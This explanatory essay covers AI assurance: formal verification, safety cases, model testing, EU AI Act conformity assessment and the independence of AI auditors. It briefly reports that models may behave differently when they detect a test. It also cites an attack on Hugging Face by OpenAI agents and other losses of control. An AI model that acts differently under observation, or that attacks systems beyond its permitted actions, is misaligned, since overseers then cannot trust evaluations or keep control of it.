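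Dickson thinks the worst AI threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading research group managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the necessary biology to a thousand years of progress in the field.

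Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model must be true but need not be exact. A proof can safely rely on a vague model, such as one that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, if the temperature always does. For the virus, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. Refusing to make any sequence that might do so would block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, suggests the simpler option of a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences from an approved list.

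The world model can also include its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a proof about n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 1,000, this minimum is 99 per cent for ten steps but 37 per cent for 1,000. Establishing q requires data about the world, so proof does not remove the need for testing.

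*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which AI learns a world model whose error can be measured. Such measurements would help support a safety certificate, but a small prediction error is not enough to make a system safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how mistakes can also enter through a system's observations, memory, planning or actions.

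Supporters would add a monitor that hands control to a simpler backup when events no longer match the world model. A commenter on Ammann's post calls this pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since engineers calculate the load on a bridge and still inspect it, but the word "guaranteed" does overstate what a proof about a model can show. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and recommends it for well-understood domains such as electrical grids.

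Cost used to be another strong objection, but it became much weaker in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Dozens of Claude agents also wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, people had expected this to take years.

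A program of a few hundred lines can check a 180-million-line proof, so nobody has to read the proof itself, but the assessor does have to read the statement it proves. If the claims software looks up the wrong customer's policy, a proof that it never exceeds the limit it has looked up doesn't show that it stays within the right customer's limit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post about a popular proof-checking language, likewise advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated code before relying on it.

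Proofs that take little effort to produce are most useful for the parts of an AI system that are ordinary software, such as payment limits, access controls and the mechanism that shuts an agent down. They are much less useful for showing that a world model is accurate.

### Safety cases

Most certificates will need more than one kind of evidence, and somebody has to explain how the pieces fit together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer divides a main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. A very short case for the claims software might look like this:

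| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | No more than 1 in 1,000 valid roof claims ends in a wrong refusal |
| Argument | The software wrongly refuses at most 2 per cent of valid claims, and the employees who review refusals miss at most 5 per cent of these errors. Five per cent of 2 per cent is 0.1 per cent |
| Evidence about the software | 40 wrong refusals in a test on 3,000 valid claims |
| Evidence about the employees | They missed 10 of 400 wrong refusals that the tester had planted in their normal work |

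Both samples are large enough to support the stated limits with 95 per cent confidence. However, the planted errors may have been easier to spot than the software's real ones. If employees miss 30 per cent of the real errors, the rate of wrong refusals could be six times the limit in the main claim. Critics can find this weakness because the developer has written the argument down.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the riskiest systems to present a positive, quantitative safety case, instead of leaving testers to look for dangers. They cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but failures fell below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers developed a better theory of structures. There is still no comparable theory of neural networks, so a safety case for a frontier model has to rely much more on tests.

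*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what a safety case could look like for cyberattacks. The case's main claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, picks test tasks to represent each one, and argues that because the model fails the tasks, it would also be unable to cause such harm in the real world. Once a model can do the tasks, the developer can no longer make this argument and has to argue instead that its safeguards are sufficient, which is harder.

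Critics worry that developers will write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. A safety case therefore needs a reader who tries to prove it wrong. The standard example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and missed serious dangers.

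### Tests of general-purpose models

An assessor can test the insurer's software on a sample of past claims. But there is no list of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, so an assessor cannot draw a representative sample or use the 3/n rule to turn a test score into a failure rate. The wording of a test can also change the result. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

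Results also depend on how well the tester draws out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Success in a test proves that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. A model that fails to break into a computer when given one short instruction may succeed with better tools, more time, a hint from an expert or simply more attempts. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it cannot do the task, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

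For reliability, the problem is reversed, because a single success may be luck. Suppose a tester shows a model one photograph of each of 100 kinds of roof damage, and the model identifies 97 correctly. The tester then shows it ten slightly different photographs of each kind, and it identifies all ten correctly for only 80 kinds. An insurer choosing a model should care more about the second figure, since its customers will send thousands of slightly different photographs of each kind of damage.

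Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports a related finding that frontier models change their behaviour, slightly on average, depending on who they infer they are talking to.

Some of these difficulties disappear if the assessor tests a finished product instead of the model inside it. Once the insurer builds a claims system on a general-purpose model and limits it to that task, the inputs are again roof photographs and policies, which the assessor can sample. Testing individual products does not work for a danger such as help with making a weapon, because someone seeking that help can choose the product with the weakest safeguards.

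## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI much as the EU already regulates toys, lifts and medical devices. The maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it in every member state. Conformity assessment applies to AI systems with a stated purpose. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which do not need a CE mark.

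### Which systems are high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others largely unregulated. It requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It does not include software that handles home insurance claims, because it covers insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health cover.

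A system is exempt from the second route if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because it influences who gets an interview. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register exempted systems, but the law firm Cooley reports that the Parliament and the member states kept the duty in a simpler form. Authorities can therefore still see who has claimed the exemption.

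In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, four experts at Germany's accreditation body describe an odd gap in the product route (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even when they belong to a dangerous class. AI that serves as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the Act, so none of the high-risk requirements apply to it.

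### From the requirements to the CE mark

The provider of the CV tool would first have to identify and reduce the risks to applicants, such as the tool marking down people who took several years off to raise children. It would have to examine the training data for bias, which matters a great deal if the data comes from an employer's past hires and most of them were men. It would write technical documentation, make the tool keep logs, and give employers instructions for use. It would also have to design the tool so that a person can oversee it and so that it reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, the provider would need a quality management system that includes a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

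Next comes the assessment. For a CV tool, the provider does this alone:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the technical documentation with the requirements for the tool.
3. It checks that the way it developed the tool, and its monitoring plan, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Signing makes the provider legally responsible for the claim that the tool conforms. The provider may then sell the tool, but a substantial modification would require a new assessment. The CE mark on a CV tool is therefore a self-declaration and does not mean that an independent laboratory has assessed the tool. Jacobs and colleagues note that the mark also does not protect the provider from product liability.

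### Who may assess what

Some systems need assessment by a notified body, which is often a private company. A member state checks the body and then notifies the Commission and the other member states of it, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification*.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as employment, education and law enforcement | The provider |
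| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the provider applies them only in part | In most cases a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names, usually a notified body |

Under the Act's own procedure, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can test the AI system. It later checks whether the provider still does what it promised. Self-assessment includes no such later check, which Jacobs and colleagues consider a serious weakness because one inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque.

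### Harmonised standards and the committee that writes them

The Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is too vague for an engineer to build to, and the Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares the drafts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately.

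That reference gives the standard its legal force. Authorities must presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the provider, but they must show why following the standard was not enough. A provider may comply in some other way, but then it has to justify every choice itself. Most companies will prefer the standard, so JTC 21 will in practice settle much of what the Act requires. For biometric systems, the committee's work also determines whether the provider needs an outside assessor.

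Work on the standards is very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026. They then decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that had passed consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would go into the next version instead. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

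By late October 2026 the Official Journal had listed one standard for the Act, EN 18286, and the rest were still in development. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for comment only in May. EN 18286 covers quality management systems, so the provider of the CV tool can now obtain a presumption that it organises its work properly, but not that the tool is accurate or its training data fair. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limit, because it covers an organisation's management system and is not a test of a product. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" seems too strong.

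### Where a maker gets stuck

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify the software behind RIOT, an art installation that shows a film whose story changes with the emotions on the viewer's face. They rebuilt the software and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six areas, but they had time for only two, reliability and fairness.

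The first version of the software chose the right emotion out of four 54 per cent of the time, and the existing documentation did not indicate a deeper problem. Tests then showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The training pictures also had no record of people's age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the software worked equally well for everyone.

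The researchers used another program to label the pictures, added more of them and trained a much larger network. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above the minimum of 60, and confidence rose to 79 per cent. Accuracy differed by about 8 percentage points between the best- and worst-served racial groups, which they judged acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 46 per cent. They did not correct this because they could find no more pictures of old people, who were not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the software met the catalogue's criteria in both areas.

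The exercise improved the software and uncovered a fault that was not apparent from the paperwork. But an outside assessor might have questioned some of the results. The researchers counted the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, yet if the 79 per cent confidence figure is an average over the same test pictures, the software was overconfident, because it was correct on only 68 per cent of them.

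The result also has no legal force, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's procedures. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics, so until the full set of standards exists, the maker of such a system must have it assessed by a notified body. That body will have no harmonised standard for accuracy or fairness to test against either. The CV tool's provider may assess the tool itself without standards, but it cannot be sure that an authority will later agree with its reading of the law.

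### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national frameworks for governance and conformity assessment.

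The Commission had proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready. The Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent slow work on standards from postponing the law. But if the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, providers will have to comply without them, which is the problem the delay was meant to solve.

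The Omnibus also clarifies how the Act treats systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment until it changes the design significantly. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and then put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

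Other amendments narrow the scheme. AI in machinery will come mainly under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028. AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

Self-assessment is cheaper than outside review. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that complying with the Act adds costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A small firm that earns €100,000 a year from its CV tool would spend roughly a quarter to two-fifths of that revenue on compliance, before paying for any additional outside review.

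Assessors are also scarce. In October 2025 the association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The Commission must keep a public list of notified bodies (European Commission, *Article 35*). If every CV tool and exam-marking program had to be assessed by these bodies, medical devices might well wait longer too.

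The argument against self-assessment is that providers have a conflict of interest, because a provider that fails its own CV-screening tool loses sales. Its customers are unlikely to correct for this because, as with the insurer's claims software, most of the harm falls on people who did not buy the product. Employers rarely notice when the tool rejects a good applicant, and the applicant rarely learns why.

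The cost of outside assessment and the shortage of assessors are good reasons to begin with self-assessment, but the shortage should ease as more assessors qualify. The Act lets the Commission later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It would make sense to start with hiring, where the people at risk have little influence over the product.

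### Can a technical standard settle a question of rights?

The EU first developed its product rules to deal with physical dangers. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable should hold, and few people would want a parliament to decide it. The AI Act uses the same approach to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and critics doubt that a committee of technical experts should decide what those rights require.

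Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs that require a particular licence, which 50 of the men and 20 of the women hold. The CV tool shortlists 90 per cent of the people with the licence and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those without it, whatever their sex. It therefore shortlists 50 men and 26 women. The tool is fair if the measure compares men and women with the same qualification, who have the same chance of being shortlisted, but unfair if it compares all applicants, because men are almost twice as likely to be shortlisted. The provider cannot equalise the shortlists without treating equally qualified men and women differently. A standard can specify how to calculate both measures, but choosing between them, or deciding how large a gap to allow, is a legal and political judgement.

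The composition of JTC 21 adds to the doubts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Part of the complaint was that CEN and CENELEC need not publish participants' names or meeting minutes, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The inquiry ended in November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, but the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*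 (2026).

Defenders of the system can point out that civil society takes part in standard-setting. ANEC, which represents consumers, helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission can also refuse to list a standard that falls short of the law, and courts can still find that a tool discriminates even if its provider followed every standard. Without standards, each provider would choose its own measure of fairness, probably the one on which its product did best.

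These are good arguments for standards on measurement, but much weaker ones for letting the committee set the limits, because an applicant who goes to court has to overcome a presumption that the committee helped to create. It would be better for standards to fix how providers measure such gaps, and for legislators and courts to decide how large a gap is lawful. The provider of the CV tool would then know exactly what to test, but would lose some of the legal certainty that harmonised standards are supposed to give.

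## Who checks, who pays and whether auditors can be trusted

An outside assessor has less reason than the maker to pass a product, but some conflict of interest remains if the maker chooses and pays the assessor. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessment can also bring in more kinds of expertise, though assessing AI well is an unsolved problem.

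### The parts of independence

An assessor's independence depends at least on who chooses it, who pays it, what it may see, what it may publish and who checks its work. Suppose the maker of the insurer's claims software hires a testing firm. The firm has a reason to be lenient, because the maker can hire a rival next year. If the maker picks which old claims the firm tests, it can leave out the difficult ones. If the contract forbids the firm to publish without permission, the maker can hide a bad result. If nobody repeats the firm's tests, the firm faces no penalty for careless work.

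An assessor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while outside auditors may lack access to critical data.

### Pollution, breast implants and the 737 MAX

The best evidence on choice and payment comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they made four changes:

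- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 per cent actually did. The changes made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

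Because the researchers chose the groups at random, the changes almost certainly caused the improvement, but they were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easy to measure again. An engineer can repeat a test of claims software in much the same way, but nobody can remeasure the chance that a frontier model will help start an epidemic.

A French breast-implant scandal shows why access matters. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its paperwork. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body under EU product law, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's purchasing records or had an implant tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time some 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

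An honest assessor can miss a fraud if it sees only what the manufacturer shows it. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and PIP had indeed hidden the industrial silicone from the company's assessors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although it must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's newer medical device law requires a surprise visit at least once every five years.

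The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. This happened in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the program and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

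Delegation still has a practical defence. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all certification itself would take about 10,000 more employees and cost $1.8 billion a year. Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated this work. Congress kept the system, but in 2020 it required the FAA to individually approve the representatives who do the work and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with them. Governments that want to assess frontier models have the same staffing problem, and most American proposals rely on assessors outside government.

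### The American schemes compared

California enacted two laws on AI assessors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would license IVOs nationally.

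| Scheme | Who hires and pays | What the assessor may see | Who receives the results | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | A state agency, which can end an IVO's designation |
| AB 1405 | The audited company | Left to the contract, but the auditor must report any gaps | The audited company | A state agency, which can remove an auditor from its register |
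| SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer and state authorities, with a summary for the public | State authorities can read the audit report |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, at any time | The developer and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, which grants the licences |

In all four schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, as factories did in Gujarat before the trial. SB 813 forbids an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result, but an IVO that gives a client a failing result may still lose next year's contract.

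SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs. The agency must have procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO that, for example, misrepresents its findings, has a conflict of interest or suffers a cybersecurity lapse. No developer has to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as a voluntary, flexible framework.

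A developer's main legal reason to take part is that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If a policyholder sues over a wrongly refused claim, the software's maker can show the court its audit, and the policyholder can reply that the audit never covered hail damage. This protection is weaker than the defence Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, has campaigned for. It seems a sensible compromise, because the maker gets some credit for a good audit but cannot rely on a weak one to avoid liability.

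From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting this kind of audit without registering with the state. Auditors may not assess their own work, and an employee who worked on the audited system for the developer within the past 12 months may not join the audit. The law is much weaker on auditors who go to work for the developer. It bars them from taking a job with the audited company only while the audit is under way, though an earlier draft would have extended the ban for 12 months afterward. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

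The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. These requirements cover compliance, not whether the developer's safety framework is adequate.

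According to King, an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would send its report on a framework's adequacy to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry. The bill would also bar states from adding audit requirements for catastrophic risks, a clause aimed at laws such as SB 315.

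King expects an IVO to lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. A June discussion draft would have let the regulator suspend or revoke licences. The version introduced in July gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write regulations on licensing and oversight, and much would depend on the grounds for revocation in those regulations.

The department could revoke an IVO's licence whenever a model it had passed proved unsafe. This would make IVOs careful, but one bad outcome is weak evidence of bad work. In the earlier example, in which 10 per cent of systems were unsafe before assessment, about three of every 100 systems certified by an honest assessor would be unsafe, compared with ten for an assessor that passed everything. A regulator could probably tell the two apart after a few hundred systems. But only a handful of developers are large enough to need an IVO, and catastrophes are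 rare, so the department would have to check the IVOs' work directly, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

Meanwhile, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies signed a four-point plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor may start work before those standards exist.

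### Evaluators inside the company

The *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), a bill submitted to California's legislature on 7 December 2026, would take the choice of assessor away from developers. The state would assign evaluators to work inside frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Bauer-Kahan cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and argues that the public knows about recent losses of control mainly because companies chose to report them.

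An embedded evaluator could ask engineers questions every day and would be much harder to deceive than an assessor who visits once a year, but might come to see things as the developer does. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the developer's systems work.

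A developer can pay for an assessor without choosing it, so payment is a separate question. Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators through government grants or a pooled fund, so that none depends financially on one developer. A levy on all large developers would resemble the central fund in Gujarat. If the state also assigned assessors, the levy would remove most of their financial reason to please a particular developer.

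### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would keep the developer's choice and try to make it useful. In their regulatory markets, private regulators compete for clients but answer to the government for results. For claims software, such a market would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum of 3 per cent wrong refusals.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods seem able to achieve this.
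3. Every company that sells claims software must buy oversight from one of them.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of a private regulator whose clients keep missing the target.

One private regulator might test each new version on old claims, while another might review a random sample of refusals every week. Companies would choose whichever method met the target with the least expense and delay. The government would not have to work out the best method itself or rewrite its rules whenever the technology changed.

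The proposal assumes that competition will improve private regulators. King makes a similar argument for IVOs, which would build up a track record, and expects developers to avoid those that are slow, incompetent or expensive. Developers probably would, but they may also avoid strict ones.

Reputation is supposed to prevent this. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a client's accounts, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But Andersen had one of the best reputations in accounting, and the risk of losing it did not make the firm stop Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. That was a small part of the firm's worldwide income but a large amount for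 the partners who handled the account. Andersen's collapse also left only four large accounting firms, which made regulators wary of destroying another. With only three or four IVOs able to assess a frontier model, a threat to revoke one's licence might not be very credible.

Evidence from other markets suggests that competition can make assessors more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study was observational, and the state capped prices, which left stations less scope to compete on price. But *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found something similar in a market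 without such a cap. As a third large agency gained market share, the established agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

Competition improves whatever the customer wants and can observe. Drivers wanted a pass, and bond issuers wanted a high rating. Hadfield and Clark address this in their fourth step, in which the government measures outcomes and punishes failure. That could work well for claims software, because an official can review a few hundred refusals and count the errors. It is much less convincing for rare disasters, because the government would have no outcomes to measure until one happened.

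### Shopping for an assessor

Even honest, competent assessors can produce unreliable certificates if a maker can try several of them and show buyers only the best result. Suppose, as before, that an assessment fails 70 per cent of unsafe systems and 5 per cent of safe ones. If the maker of an unsafe system may try three assessors, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is

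1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

So 66 per cent of unsafe systems pass, instead of 30 per cent. Nearly all the safe ones pass too. If 10 per cent of the systems submitted are unsafe, the unsafe share of certified systems doubles from 3.4 to 6.8 per cent. With five attempts it reaches 8.5 per cent, not far below the 10 per cent a buyer would face without certification.

The same three assessments would be very useful if the only change were that the maker could not hide failures from buyers. Only 2.7 per cent of unsafe systems would pass all three, compared with about 86 per cent of safe ones. Among systems with three passes, about 0.35 per cent would be unsafe.

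In practice, assessors' errors are unlikely to be independent. If all three assessors use the same test, an unsafe system that fails once will probably fail again, so its maker gains less by shopping around. Regulatory markets encourage assessors to use different methods, which makes their errors more independent and gives an unsafe system a better chance of passing at least one assessment. A maker can also ask around for the most lenient assessor and hire it first.

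AB 1405 does little to prevent any of this, because the auditor's report goes to the audited company, which can withhold it and hire another auditor. Requiring auditors to register each engagement before it begins and report how it ended would expose this practice at little cost. The FRONTIER Act's rule that the Commerce Department receives every IVO report would also make a failure hard to hide. However, developers could still choose a lenient IVO unless someone else assigned one to them.

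### Objections from business groups

Business groups object that governments are creating duties for a profession that hardly exists. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told California's Senate in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. The California Chamber of Commerce and other groups called the field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and face legal consequences for misconduct.

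Kim and colleagues agree that systems for training and accrediting AI auditors are at an early stage. They tried their own assessment method on two systems, a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found problems specific to each system, but they say the method needs larger and longer studies. The same is true of the field as a whole.

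The lack of an established auditing profession is a good reason to introduce audits gradually, but it is a weak objection to AB 1405, because the bill sets rules of conduct for auditors and a procedure for removing those who break them. The California Assembly committee drew much the same conclusion from the groups' letter, finding that the main obstacle was the absence of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. Audits may also have to be required before a profession can develop, since few people will train to do audits that nobody has to buy. The timing is awkward because Illinois's audits begin in 2028, while California may not open its register until 2029.

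Registration fees could also keep small auditors out. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites a state estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees covered the full cost and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university group or a small non-profit probably could not. The public would then lose some of the assessors that depend least on developers' money.

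The Business Software Alliance argues that state rules bypass the international bodies that normally write standards. TechNet, another trade group, warns that Ohio, Connecticut and California could each define best practice differently and subject developers to incompatible requirements. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member state commission proposed in an earlier draft of SB 813 could know enough to set standards for health care, finance and every other field. California dropped the commission and told its agency to consult working groups and to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. A single federal scheme would resolve conflicts between state rules more completely, but Congress would have to pass one.

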